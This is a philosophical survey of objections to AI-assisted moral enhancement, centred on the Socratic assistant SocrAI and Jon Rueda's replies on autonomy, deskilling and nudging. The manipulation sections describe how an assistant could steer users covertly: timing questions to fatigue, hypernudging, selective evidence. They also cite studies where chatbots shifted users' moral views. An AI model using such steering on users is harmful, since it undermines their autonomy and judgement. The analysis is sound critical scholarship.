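# Objections to AI-assisted moral enhancement and Jon Rueda's replies

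## What Rueda defends and what he concedes

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of how people judge or act morally. People have long attempted it through education, religion, literature and law. Since the start of this century, philosophers have debated newer means, first drugs and brain stimulation and more recently artificial intelligence. Jon Rueda, a Spanish moral philosopher trained at the University of Granada, argues that a suitable AI assistant could help people reason better about moral questions. Critics fear that it would weaken people's autonomy and moral skills. They also expect manipulation, hidden bias and a poor fit with people's varied moral outlooks. Rueda has written little on the subject, and many of the replies to these objections come from his colleagues Francisco Lara, Jan Deckers and Blanca Rodríguez-López.

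Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human morality evolved for a kind of society that no longer exists, and that biological intervention was urgent. Candidates included oxytocin, serotonin and magnetic stimulation of the brain, which advocates hoped would make people more trusting and more willing to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) listed the usual worries about health, autonomy and personal identity, and added that trusting untrustworthy people is no moral improvement. They argued that acting well also requires understanding the situation and having reasons for what one does. They proposed software instead because it can target a person's reasoning without changing their biology.

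### Machines that decide, advisor models and SocrAI

An AI moral assistant is any AI system intended to help a person with moral questions. At one extreme, the machine decides and the person obeys. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further and suggested that ethical robots should replace humanity, while others wanted machines to override or correct human choices. Lara and Deckers call this "exhaustive enhancement" and reject it because people disagree about which ethical theory to build in, programmers make mistakes, and a machine that settled every moral question would keep morality from developing further.

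They also deny that a computer can be a moral agent at all. In their example, Geoff, who grew up eating mussels, finds an unknown animal on a beach that looks like a mussel. A program with parameters fixed in advance would treat it as one, whereas Geoff might change his mind if the creature spoke to him as he was about to cook it. The premise about fixed parameters fits the rule-based software of earlier decades better than today's language models, but Lara and Deckers also base their argument on emotional sensitivity.

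Advisor models leave the decision with the user. In Savulescu and Hannah Maslen's 2015 proposal, the user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an Artificial Moral Advisor that would come in several versions. A Catholic unsure how her church's principles apply, for example, could choose one set up by Catholic experts. The program would then work out what an "ideal observer" would recommend. This is an imagined judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but who shares the user's values. Lara and Deckers object that the user's part ends too early. She doesn't have to follow the reasoning from her values to the advice, so if the machine broke down she might decide no better than before. Nothing prompts her to question the values themselves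 either.

Their alternative is a Socratic assistant, a conversational program that questions the user's reasoning and gives no verdict. The user always offers the first answer and always has the last word. Lara and Deckers gave the program six functions:

- empirical support, which means checking factual claims against databases and pointing out when a judgement rests on a false one;
- conceptual clarity, for words such as "death", "guilt" and "person" that carry several meanings;
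- logic, including fallacies and clashes of principle, as when someone defends one act because it serves everyone's happiness and another because it respects a person regardless of everyone's happiness;
- ethical plausibility, by telling the user what the main ethical theories hold on the issue and when her view departs a long way from common sense or the law;
- awareness of personal limits, with sensors that register lack of sleep, hunger, heat or noise;
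- advice on carrying out a decision once the user has reached it.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, named the system SocrAI and added the use of virtual reality to show how another person thinks and feels. He limited this function to understanding the other person, without encouraging users to want to help, because he wanted to keep the system value-neutral, favouring no particular view of what is right or good. SocrAI would still hold users to procedural standards, which cover how to reason but not what to conclude. Programmers would write those standards in, and the system would learn from users' replies how best to apply them. Lara also wanted it to have no human or animal form, so that users would not grow attached to it.

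Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, sorts the field in much the same way, into substitutive, value-driven and value-open enhancement.

An invented case illustrates the difference between an advisor model and SocrAI. Marta, an accountant, discovers that a colleague and friend has claimed expenses for trips he never took. Unsure whether to report him, she consults an advisor model, in which she ranked honesty first and loyalty third some months ago. The program combines that ranking with the sums involved and the firm's rules, and recommends that she go to the compliance office. She can refuse, or she can move loyalty to the top and get different advice, perhaps to speak to him first. Either way, she never has to work out why honesty should outweigh loyalty in this case.

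SocrAI would first ask Marta what she thinks she should do. Suppose she intends to keep quiet because nobody is harmed. The program asks what she counts as harm, and whether she knows that the money comes from a budget her own team shares. Ten minutes earlier, she wanted a stranger in another department reported for something smaller, so it asks how the two cases differ. It also mentions that she slept four hours. Marta may end up reporting her friend, talking to him, or keeping quiet for a better reason. If she decides to report him, the program helps her find the right channel and consider who else the report will affect.

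This is more work. Lara admits that many users will find it unpleasant to see their beliefs undermined, and that perhaps only people who already care about examining their lives will be willing to take part.

### The argument that an AI can be a moral expert

Rueda's main contribution is the argument that SocrAI would deserve to be called a moral expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) make this argument in *Artificial moral experts*, taking SocrAI largely as Lara and Deckers designed it. Lara and Deckers had never called it a moral expert. They saw it as an instructor, and Lara confirmed to Rodríguez-López and Rueda that he wanted to distinguish it from the rival advisors.

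The argument begins with the claim that moral experts exist. An expert knows an unusual amount about a subject, and is unusually good at applying that knowledge, compared with some group of people. Rodríguez-López and Rueda borrow the philosopher T. C. McConnell's definition of a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help people see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do. SocrAI could qualify only under the second part of this definition, because it never tells anyone what they ought to do.

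They offer little direct proof that moral experts exist. They think it would be peculiar if ethics were the only field without experts, and they acknowledge that the case for moral experts in the literature consists mostly of replies to objections. They address objections based on disagreement among philosophers and the value of autonomy, along with two others that would rule out moral expertise of any kind.

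One objection is that ethics has no objective truths, so there is nothing to be an expert in. Rodríguez-López and Rueda give three answers. First, the objection assumes that moral realism is false. Second, even if moral judgements are subjective, there may be standards for ranking them, as there are in literary, music and film criticism. Third, expertise in other fields does not always consist in knowing truths. People consult economists and genetic counsellors for well-reasoned answers that involve probabilities and value judgements.

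The last answer is the best of these, since it works without settling whether moral truths exist. But it treats expertise as reasoning well rather than being right, which fits poorly with a later passage where Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest recognising moral experts by how often they answer moral questions correctly. An example in their notes makes this less of a problem. A hot-headed man keeps finding, a few days after each quarrel, that he agrees with what his calmer friend thought at the time. He can call the friend's answers correct by his own considered standards, without appealing to objective moral facts. This gives him a reason to trust the friend, but someone with different considered standards might not have that reason.

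The other objection is that everyone is already a moral expert, so in effect nobody is. All adults have a moral sense and make moral judgements daily, and Kant's followers add that anyone of good will can recognise the moral law. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that some people can still be better at moral judgement than others. This seems right on a comparative definition of expertise. Nearly every adult can argue a case, for example, but some do it far better than others.

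Rodríguez-López and Rueda next argue that asking for moral advice is reasonable. Familiar rules such as keeping promises and not lying sometimes conflict or fail to cover a new situation, and sometimes a person is too closely involved to trust her own judgement. Doctors and lawyers consult colleagues in such cases. Rodríguez-López and Rueda even suggest that not asking can be a moral fault. They count any help with deciding as advice, including a list of considerations to weigh, and they hold that seeking it is compatible with autonomy.

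Rodríguez-López and Rueda stress that moral expertise requires understanding, a grasp of how facts and reasons fit together, and it is doubtful whether an AI system has any. They do not settle the question. If SocrAI points out that a user is shifting between two senses of a word, the user understands her own position better, whether or not the program understands anything. They claim only that a machine can give moral advice, not that it can act morally, so they also avoid a dispute with Lara and Deckers over moral agency.

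The move succeeds under McConnell's definition, but it weakens their claim. They had just emphasized a condition for people that they now drop for machines, and the remaining claim is close to saying that SocrAI would be useful. A good workbook of ethical questions would partly meet the same test, though it could not respond to the reader's answers.

Finally, they argue that SocrAI is the best candidate because advisor models leave users passive, while SocrAI makes advice "a two-way street" and favours no substantive moral position. They compare it to a satellite navigation system, arguing that people who accept help finding a holiday destination have even more reason to accept it when they are morally lost. The comparison fits an advisor model better, since a navigation system tells the driver where to turn.

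### What Rueda concedes

Rueda was more guarded in Nautilus' interview *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (30 January 2023). He answers yes to the title question, but says that the article is optimistic and leaves many concerns aside. The first he raises is the protection of the data that users generate when they talk to such a system. He adds that AI might shape people's character, manipulate them or nudge them towards certain behaviour. They might also come to depend on it and lose the ability to judge for themselves, which philosophers call moral deskilling. He would be more protective of children, who are still developing their autonomy, though he thinks good tools could help them too. He does not expect AI to cure human partiality, because it can reproduce and amplify human biases.

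In the article, Rodríguez-López and Rueda called a version of the worry about deskilling easy to dismiss. In the later interview, Rueda treats deskilling as a real long-term danger, but he links it to systems that fail to protect autonomy, and he believes that SocrAI would protect it.

Rueda had met the same worries earlier, in a critical note submitted to the Spanish philosophy journal *Daimon* in January 2022. *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* (Rueda, 2023) discusses a book edited by Lara and Savulescu. In one chapter, Aníbal Monasterio-Astobiza supports AI for moral enhancement but admits three problems. Programmers would struggle to make a system account for the full range of human values. It is hard to prevent AI from manipulating or deceiving people as they decide. Regular use of such assistants could also cause people's moral abilities to atrophy. Rueda reports these problems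 but does not answer them in the note.

Rueda attacks the chapter's claim that automation is inevitable. Monasterio-Astobiza argues that continuing to automate life and work may dehumanise people, but that they must carry on because problems such as climate change and pandemics will overwhelm them otherwise. Rueda finds this too deterministic because automation proceeds unevenly, alternatives to it exist, and even a society that wanted computers to help with moral decisions would have to choose among very different designs. He also thinks it is circular to propose automation as the solution to problems that automation causes. He answers the separate argument that AI could make up for defects in human moral psychology by saying that AI also has biases and makes errors, which advocates have largely ignored.

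In the note, Rueda also objects to Savulescu and Maslen's term "moral AI", which to him suggests a machine that behaves morally. He prefers "AI for ethics" (*IA para la ética*), since the aim is for people to decide better. The term covers more than moral enhancement. A hospital might use AI to help distribute scarce organs, or a government might use it to gather citizens' moral attitudes to a disputed technology, to inform a decision that officials would still make. Rueda thinks the debate had overlooked such decisions, which could become more ethical without anyone becoming a better moral reasoner.

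### From theory to working system

In 2023 SocrAI existed only as a theoretical model. Rodríguez-López and Rueda set aside the question of whether engineers could build it. Rueda told Nautilus that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had approached Lara.

Two years earlier, Lara had listed conversation as one of the obstacles, because the virtual assistants of the time missed nuance and implied meaning, which made talking to them slow and sometimes pointless. He thought human teachers were much better at conversation. He hoped for progress from IBM's Project Debater, which argues with people using material from large document collections, and from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Ordinary chatbots now converse fluently about moral questions, so that obstacle is gone. Another of Lara's reservations still applies. He noted that developers had built these systems to argue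 as convincingly as possible, and that they would need to be adapted to SocrAI's educational purpose.

No one seems to have published a working SocrAI. Lara Sánchez (Lara's full surname) and Rodríguez-López (2024) wrote in *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy* that assistants able to teach moral judgement were "not far off". Galatolo and colleagues (2025) complained in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that philosophers who point to language models as moral assistants never specify the requirements a model would have to meet. They drew on the philosophical literature to build a formal framework for examining current models.

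Rueda seems to have published nothing more on AI moral assistants since 2023. Under his full surname, he and a colleague introduced a 2024 issue of the journal *Enrahonar*, but their introduction, *A political turn to the genetic enhancement debate* (Alonso and Rueda Etxebarria, 2024), is about genetic enhancement. In the same issue, Neira Castro (2024) defended SocrAI in *De la biomillora moral a la IA per a la millora moral*, proposed three criteria for assessing and improving its safety and effectiveness, and argued that work on moral enhancement must also consider political and economic incentives.

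## Autonomy and the loss of moral skill

Philosophers raised the autonomy objection against human moral experts long before anyone proposed artificial ones. The objection is partly a claim that people ought to live by their own moral judgement and partly a prediction that those who stop using it will gradually lose it.

### The case for judging for oneself

David Archard denied in 2011 that moral philosophers are, or should be, moral experts. Rodríguez-López and Rueda quote his view that people should not live "by the lights of moral judgments they do not themselves make". They also cite Arthur Caplan's political version of this view, that democratic liberalism credits every person with the capacity to lead her own moral life. Alison Hills argues that to act well, a person must understand why her action is right. Moral deference fails this test because it means acting on another's judgement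 without grasping the reasons for it. If Marta, the accountant with the dishonest friend, reports him only because a program told her to, she may do the right thing. But she can't explain to him why it was right, and she will be no better prepared for the next case.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, applied the worry about lost skill to machines in 2015. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) builds on her account. Vallor argues that moral skill comes from repeated practice in suitable conditions. No formula covers every situation, so people need "considerable interpretive effort" to notice what matters in each one. If software does this for them, they get less practice and the ability fades. Landes and colleagues compare this to drivers losing their ability to navigate when they rely on satellite navigation. The comparison is awkward for Rodríguez-López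 and Rueda, who recommend SocrAI by likening it to satellite navigation. A driver can reasonably give up map-reading for a more useful skill, but Landes and colleagues follow Vallor in denying that gaining another skill could make up for lost moral skill, which they consider part of being human.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023) argue in *AI Moral Enhancement* that losing moral skill should worry even someone who cares only about good outcomes. Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check a machine's advice against, so people need their own judgement to tell whether the advice is any good. If they let that judgement atrophy, they can no longer catch the machine's mistakes. A more competent machine increases the danger, because people will rely on it more. This is the critics' best argument, since it holds even if moral skill has no value in itself.

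Volkman and Gabriels also fear moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse questionable behaviour. A chief executive does this by answering a moral question in purely economic terms, and a user of an AI system could do it by saying "the program recommended it". Mensch and Ochasi (2025), in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, extend the point to organisations whose members hold different moral outlooks. They argue from existing research that an AI system whose developers follow a rival moral tradition can lead people to accept conduct their own beliefs would rule out.

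Landes and colleagues use an everyday example to show what deference lacks. Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who believes him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. They call it deference when she takes his word and inspiration when she looks. The difference hardly matters for rain, but it matters in ethics because a person who understands why something is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases. Someone who has learned on authority not to steal from a friend, without understanding why stealing is wrong, will struggle with the next case of theft. She also has to doubt what she learned if the authority proves unreliable. If the authority is an AI and she loses access to it, she is no better off than before she used it.

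They also cite arguments by Fileva and Howell. Fileva holds that everyone has a duty to exercise moral reasoning, so people who defer are free-riding on their community's moral thinking. Howell argues that deference deprives people of the practice that builds character. A man who becomes vegan solely because a philosopher friend told him to may behave well, but he doesn't yet see what was wrong with his old diet.

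### Asking, understanding and deferring

Rodríguez-López and Rueda first reply that people can consult moral experts without giving up their autonomy, just as patients can consult doctors, because they still choose whom to ask and whether to follow the advice. The comparison holds for asking for advice but is weaker for following it, because a doctor typically supplies medical facts and leaves the patient to weigh them by her own values, whereas someone who asks for moral advice may be letting the adviser do the weighing.

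Rodríguez-López and Rueda treat following advice as a separate question. They hold that a moral expert explains the reasons for advice, and that a person who understands those reasons and acts on them is fully autonomous. This is their strongest reply. It meets Hills's demand because someone who understands the reasons is no longer deferring.

They also defend some deference, drawing on David Enoch, McConnell, and Karen Jones and François Schroeter. Understanding matters in morality, but so does doing the right thing. A person may be wise to follow an expert she has good grounds to trust if a decision is urgent or she cannot grasp the reasons herself. They add that someone who cares only about her own moral understanding is as much at fault as someone who never cares about it. A junior doctor with two minutes to decide whether to override a patient's refusal would be foolish to ignore an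 experienced colleague in order to work out the ethics herself.

That argument defends single acts of deference, but Vallor worries about their cumulative effect. Marta could freely choose to trust an adviser every time and still find after ten years that she could no longer manage without one.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend moral deference in some cases, but they don't extend this defence to SocrAI. They say that it never gives advice of the form "you should do X", so its users have nothing to defer to. They also call uncritical deference to any AI adviser, even the best, undesirable. But they find deference easiest to justify in urgent cases, where SocrAI would be least useful because nobody has time for a Socratic dialogue. An advisor model could at least give an answer. They don't explain why people may defer to a trusted colleague but should not defer to a program with an equally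 good record.

Rueda and Rodríguez-López fault advisor models for leaving users passive, and Rueda told Nautilus that these models won't improve people's capacity to make their own decisions. This is a fair criticism of a program that only turns a ranking of values into a recommendation. It is less convincing against one that explains its recommendations, as current chatbots do at length when asked. A user who understood and accepted the explanation would meet the condition that Rodríguez-López and Rueda set for taking a human expert's advice autonomously.

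SocrAI still has the advantage of giving users more practice, because it makes them produce reasons before it responds. Lara argues that nobody can strengthen a person's morality without taking her autonomy seriously, and he treats autonomy as something an assistant can foster through dialogue. On that view, taking a user's autonomy seriously means helping her become better at making the final decision as well as leaving it to her.

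### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes and colleagues start from the fear of deskilling and argue for the Socratic design by applying the contrast between deference and inspiration to software. An authority machine gives advice for users to take at face value, such as telling them to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine gives users something to think through, perhaps by asking why someone might choose the pizza. Only the authority machine takes over the thinking that keeps users' moral skills in use.

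Landes and colleagues class advisor models as authority machines because of how users respond to them as well as how the software works. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust a program that applies those values. They may also feel that their moral work is over once they have set it up. If the program gives no reasons for its advice, nothing prompts them to think again. The Socratic assistant, by contrast, has users find and fix the weak points in their thinking. Landes and colleagues also approve of iSAGE, a proposed language model that would analyze a person's past decisions and help her see whether they match her values.

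Their account supports Rodríguez-López and Rueda on one point, that a source of inspiration doesn't have to understand anything. In another example from that account, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot could help in the same way, whether or not it has beliefs or moral understanding.

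An AI that never says "you should do X" may still give users something to defer to, because what matters is how they take its output. Landes and colleagues observe that a question can carry a verdict, as when someone asks a diner whether she is *sure* she wants the steak. A flat assertion can also start her thinking if she treats it as a claim to examine. When SocrAI asks Marta how her friend's case differs from the stranger's, she may hear an instruction to report him. SocrAI is also meant to tell users when their views differ greatly from common sense or the law, and a nervous user could easily defer to that.

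Landes and colleagues recognise the difficulty of getting users to respect an inspiration machine enough to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they obey it. They leave open how designers could achieve this, and they admit that it conflicts with the usual expectation that an assistant will make life easier.

Their own case also has a gap, because they define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives but argue mostly about understanding. Marta might understand exactly why she should report her friend and still keep quiet because she is afraid of losing him. Lara expects people to be more strongly motivated by decisions they reach through demanding debate, but this prediction also needs testing.

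### The "moral cripples" exchange

Rodríguez-López and Rueda respond briefly to unnamed critics' claim that people who get used to moral advice may become "moral cripples". They call this prediction of lost skill easy to dismiss because it is an empirical claim without data. They also suggest, following McConnell, that people may gain moral knowledge by consulting an expert and acting on the advice.

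The demand for data is reasonable, but a lack of evidence for a harm does not show that the harm won't occur. The demand also counts against their own position. Their claim that SocrAI's neutrality would help users make reflective decisions, and so avoid the risk of becoming moral cripples, is also empirical, and nobody could have tested it because SocrAI existed only in theory. Volkman and Gabriels are more careful about the AI discussion partners they favour, saying that whether these would exercise users' abilities enough to improve them is "an empirical matter".

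McConnell's suggestion is more promising, but it does little to defend an adviser who only issues verdicts. A bare verdict may teach Marta that she ought to report this friend on this occasion, but she needs to understand why in order to handle other cases. An adviser who explains the reasons can help her do that, so the suggestion counts against the strongest version of the objection, which holds that any regular use of moral advice is harmful.

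Rueda's more worried remarks to Nautilus are compatible with this dismissal, because a danger can be possible without being documented. But the remarks are more defensible. Rueda, Juan Ignacio del Valle and Joan Llorca Albareda also ask, in their 2023 chapter *Ethics of Virtual Assistants*, whether regular use of virtual assistants could make people cognitively dependent.

### Evidence on skill

There is little data on moral deskilling. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The work they found on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews, with a few systematic reviews. They cite one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose modest result they consider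 consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work. They looked only for harms and did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review cannot show whether AI does more harm than good.

Research on learning offers some indirect evidence. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, who found that ChatGPT helped students overall, but that learning tended to decline when students used it for a long time or let it replace their own thinking. Other work in the review suggests that designs that add some friction or provoke users to think can preserve users' control. If moral reasoning responds in the same way, these findings favour SocrAI over advisor models, but they also suggest that even a good assistant could become harmful with prolonged use.

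Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested how well language models can play the Socratic role. They instructed five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to adopt four personas: a Socratic questioner that refused to give direct answers, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor, and a "virtue exemplar" meant to combine questioning, care and analysis. Each model faced six dilemmas in each persona, including whether to report fraud at work, whether to keep a friend's offence secret, and what to do about relying on AI for decisions.

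Every conversation had three scripted turns. The researchers asked for help, then expressed distress or raised a difficulty, and finally asked what the model would choose in the user's place. The conversations produced 360 observations. Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on support for autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, value neutrality, constructive challenge and relationship building.

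| Persona | Mean rating | Score adjusted for balance |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.950 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 4.864 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 5.363 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 3.125 |

The adjustment penalises uneven performance. Wu and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation across the six dimensions from each mean, by multiplying the mean by a balance score (one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean). The Socratic persona did best on supporting autonomy, helping with thinking and staying neutral, but it fell from first place to third because it was weak on emotion. The virtue exemplar came first because its ratings were nearly equal across the dimensions. Someone who wants practice in reasoning, and has friends for comfort, might reasonably prefer the Socratic persona.

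The scores need some caution. The principal researcher alone rated about 80% of the material. The coding scheme also gave top marks for autonomy to replies telling the user that only she could decide, and the Socratic instructions would produce replies much like these. More importantly, no real users took part, so the experiment shows that current models can adopt a Socratic manner but did not measure whether this helps anyone reason better. Wu and colleagues recommend the Socratic persona only for users who ask to explore their values, and they would stop the questioning at any sign of danger to the user.

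A direct test would measure people's moral reasoning after they stopped using an assistant. Over several months, one group could use an advisor model that explains its advice, another a Socratic assistant, and a third no assistant. Everyone would then face unfamiliar dilemmas alone. Volkman and Gabriels suggest suitable measures, namely the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of a person's contributions to moral discussion. Rueda's optimism would be supported if the Socratic group did better than the group without an assistant, and the critics' view would be supported if both assisted groups did worse than that group.

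### Better decisions without better judges

Even a proven loss of moral skill might not be a decisive objection to using AI. Rueda says in his *Daimon* note that decisions can become more ethical without anyone becoming a better moral reasoner. This point could answer the fear of deskilling, though he doesn't offer it as a reply. For example, a patient waiting for a kidney has more at stake in a fair allocation than in the committee's moral development. Landes and colleagues care more about motives than consequences because their subject is moral enhancement, whereas Rueda is discussing the wider uses of AI in ethical decisions.

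Volkman and Gabriels's argument limits his point. A committee that had lost the ability to judge fairness could not tell if the software began to allocate kidneys unfairly. Better decisions would therefore still depend on some people, though perhaps not everyone, keeping their moral skills.

Children are a special case because they have yet to acquire the moral skills that adults risk losing. An adult who stops using an assistant may recover old habits of judgement, but a child who has always used one may have none to recover. This supports Rueda's caution about children, though he pointed out to Nautilus that children already use technologies that shape their preferences. The AI studies that Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed were almost all of adults and university students, so they provide little guidance on how cautious to be with children.

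## Manipulation and nudging

When SocrAI questions Marta about her dishonest friend, its sensors would register whether she is hungry or short of sleep, and its records would hold her earlier answers. A program with that information could wait until she is tired, ask about loyalty instead of honesty, and leave her believing that she had reached the conclusion on her own. This manipulation would take only one conversation and could work on a capable moral reasoner, so the objection doesn't depend on any loss of skill.

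### Robots that nudge and software that learns

A nudge steers people towards a choice by changing how the options are presented, without banning any of them or changing incentives much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea. For example, a cafeteria might display healthy food more prominently, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin (2015) asked whether companion robots may nudge their users to be more ethical. As their example of ethics, they used John Rawls's second principle of justice, which accepts social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the worst off in particular. A robot might smile when a child shares her toys and look disappointed when she refuses. In an interview with the online magazine Inverse, Arkin compared such a robot to the angel on a film character's shoulder,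 without the devil. He thinks a robot can do more than a phone because it is physically present, and people behave differently around it.

The child remains free to keep her toys, but Lara considers this freedom too limited because the robot influences the child's character traits without giving her reasons. The designer also chooses the direction of the nudge, so the robot would push a user who thinks that people deserve whatever they earn towards a view she rejects.

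In *Hypernudge*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) described a kind of steering that is hard to notice. Software searches large amounts of data for correlations that people could not otherwise observe, then uses them to shape the information that surrounds a decision. Yeung argues that this channels people's choices in the direction the designer prefers. An ordinary nudge, such as a cafeteria's fruit display, is the same for everyone, but a hypernudge is personal, changes constantly as the software learns, and depends on algorithms that users cannot inspect. In a conversation, the software could adjust the order of its questions, which facts it mentions and when it mentions them.

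### Rueda's short answer and Lara's precautions

Rueda says very little in reply. In their article, he and Rodríguez-López ask for systems that manipulate users as little as possible, but they don't explain how to achieve this, and they seem to accept that some manipulation may remain. In his remarks to Nautilus about manipulation and data protection, Rueda offers no solution either, and he points out that data from users' conversations would help improve the system. This makes the problem harder, because the records that would help SocrAI ask Marta better questions would also be useful to a manipulator.

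Lara would not give SocrAI a human or animal form. He also rules out "affective computing", by which he means techniques that let machines imitate a user's emotions and attitudes. People are drawn to those who resemble them, so such techniques could make users dependent or help a malicious designer manipulate them. Lara also wants users to be able to pause the dialogue and ask where information comes from and how authoritative the source is.

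These precautions would help against emotional pressure and bad information. They would help less against selective evidence, since a program could draw on sound sources and still mention only those that support one view. They also do not specify who may store Marta's answers, or for how long.

### Which nudges a Socratic assistant may use

In their 2024 paper, Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López go further and propose that SocrAI itself use nudges. They distinguish three kinds. The first triggers a mental shortcut, as when smaller plates lead people to eat less. The second uses an automatic reaction to interrupt a shortcut and make people think. The third simply informs people, for example through reminders or a cooling-off period.

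They then name three marks of manipulation:

- it serves aims alien to the person, such as a company's interests or someone else's moral principles;
- it lacks transparency;
- it is hard to resist.

They hold that SocrAI avoids the first mark because it favours no moral position, so they judge each nudge mainly by the other two.

| Nudge | Kind | Transparent? | Easy to resist? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
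| Stressing that a source is credible, or warning of a bias | Informs or interrupts a shortcut | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pointing out a conflict with the user's earlier statements | Interrupts a shortcut | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A coloured light that warns of poor conditions for deciding | Informs | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Recalling commitments, praising progress, comparing the user with others | Mostly informs | Yes | Depends on the user | Allowed for suitable users |
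| Wording questions so as to push the user towards doubt | Triggers a shortcut | No, or too late | No | Rejected |

They also reject virtual reality that overwhelms users with a victim's feelings, but accept the more limited use Lara had proposed. Rueda did contribute to this answer, which draws on his earlier work with Lara on virtual reality and empathy.

In 2021, Lara held that nudges which trigger shortcuts significantly limit autonomy because they bypass deliberation. In the paper, he and Rodríguez-López deny that bypassing reflection is in itself a threat to autonomy. Someone who always takes the nearest dish in a cafeteria is equally autonomous, they argue, whether the fruit is there by chance or by design. That seems right about the cafeteria, where she wasn't deliberating anyway. But people would consult SocrAI in order to think, and a nudge that cut their thinking short would defeat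 that purpose. The change makes little difference to the verdicts, because Lara and Rodríguez-López still reject misleading wording.

Their change of mind about transparency matters more. In 2021, Lara thought that opaque algorithms prevented hypernudges from being transparent. In the later paper, they require only that an attentive user could grasp what a cue means, such as a sad face when she misses a diet target, even if she doesn't understand the algorithm behind it. The sad face meets this standard. But if SocrAI picks one question out of a hundred because it changed the minds of similar users, the question looks like any other, and Marta couldn't tell that it was chosen for this reason. Their own example counts against them, since they say that a government could announce that it will use subliminal advertising to promote toothbrushing and citizens still couldn't check when or why it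 was doing so.

Some of the other verdicts are doubtful too. The paper first presents road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster as a nudge that prompts reflection, but later presents similar markings as manipulation, because drivers brake before they can think. The authors would also have SocrAI compare users with other people only when the comparison is flattering, which is hardly transparent. They accept that motivational nudges would require studying each user's psychology first, so the safeguard would create the kind of profile that makes hypernudging possible.

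### Experiments on AI moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported the best-known early result in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They showed each participant one of these answers, then asked for a judgement on a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. The participant could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person or, in another version, stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The advice moved judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version, yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference to its influence.

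Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. The effect may be smaller among people who pay less attention. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, although it did not influence some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

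These studies leave open whether people were weighing the advice or just accepting it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. In the first study, of 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher made no difference. In the second, 490 people first talked to a chatbot that gave either sensible or absurd answers, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. The chatbot's later moral advice was equally persuasive whether its earlier answers had been sensible or absurd.

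The third study, of 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without any. A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people go along with advice that "seems good enough". If so, open sources may not protect users as Lara hopes, because few people may bother to look at them. But the version without reasons still restated the dilemma, including the $300 offer, which is the main reason to break the promise. Participants may have weighed the offer for themselves.

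In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a talk on a series of online studies, Krügel reports similar evidence about warnings: people ignored information that clearly disqualified an AI adviser but took it into account when the adviser was human.

Two experiments suggest that a chatbot's designer could choose which way users' moral views shift. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how much they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, without further contact, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may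 have remembered their earlier answers.

The second study, of 274 people, included a group that used no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, which made them less willing to vote for 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions, even though the conversations had not been about policy. Lyu and colleagues warn of covert "moral engineering", in which a system's design gradually shapes its users' moral beliefs.

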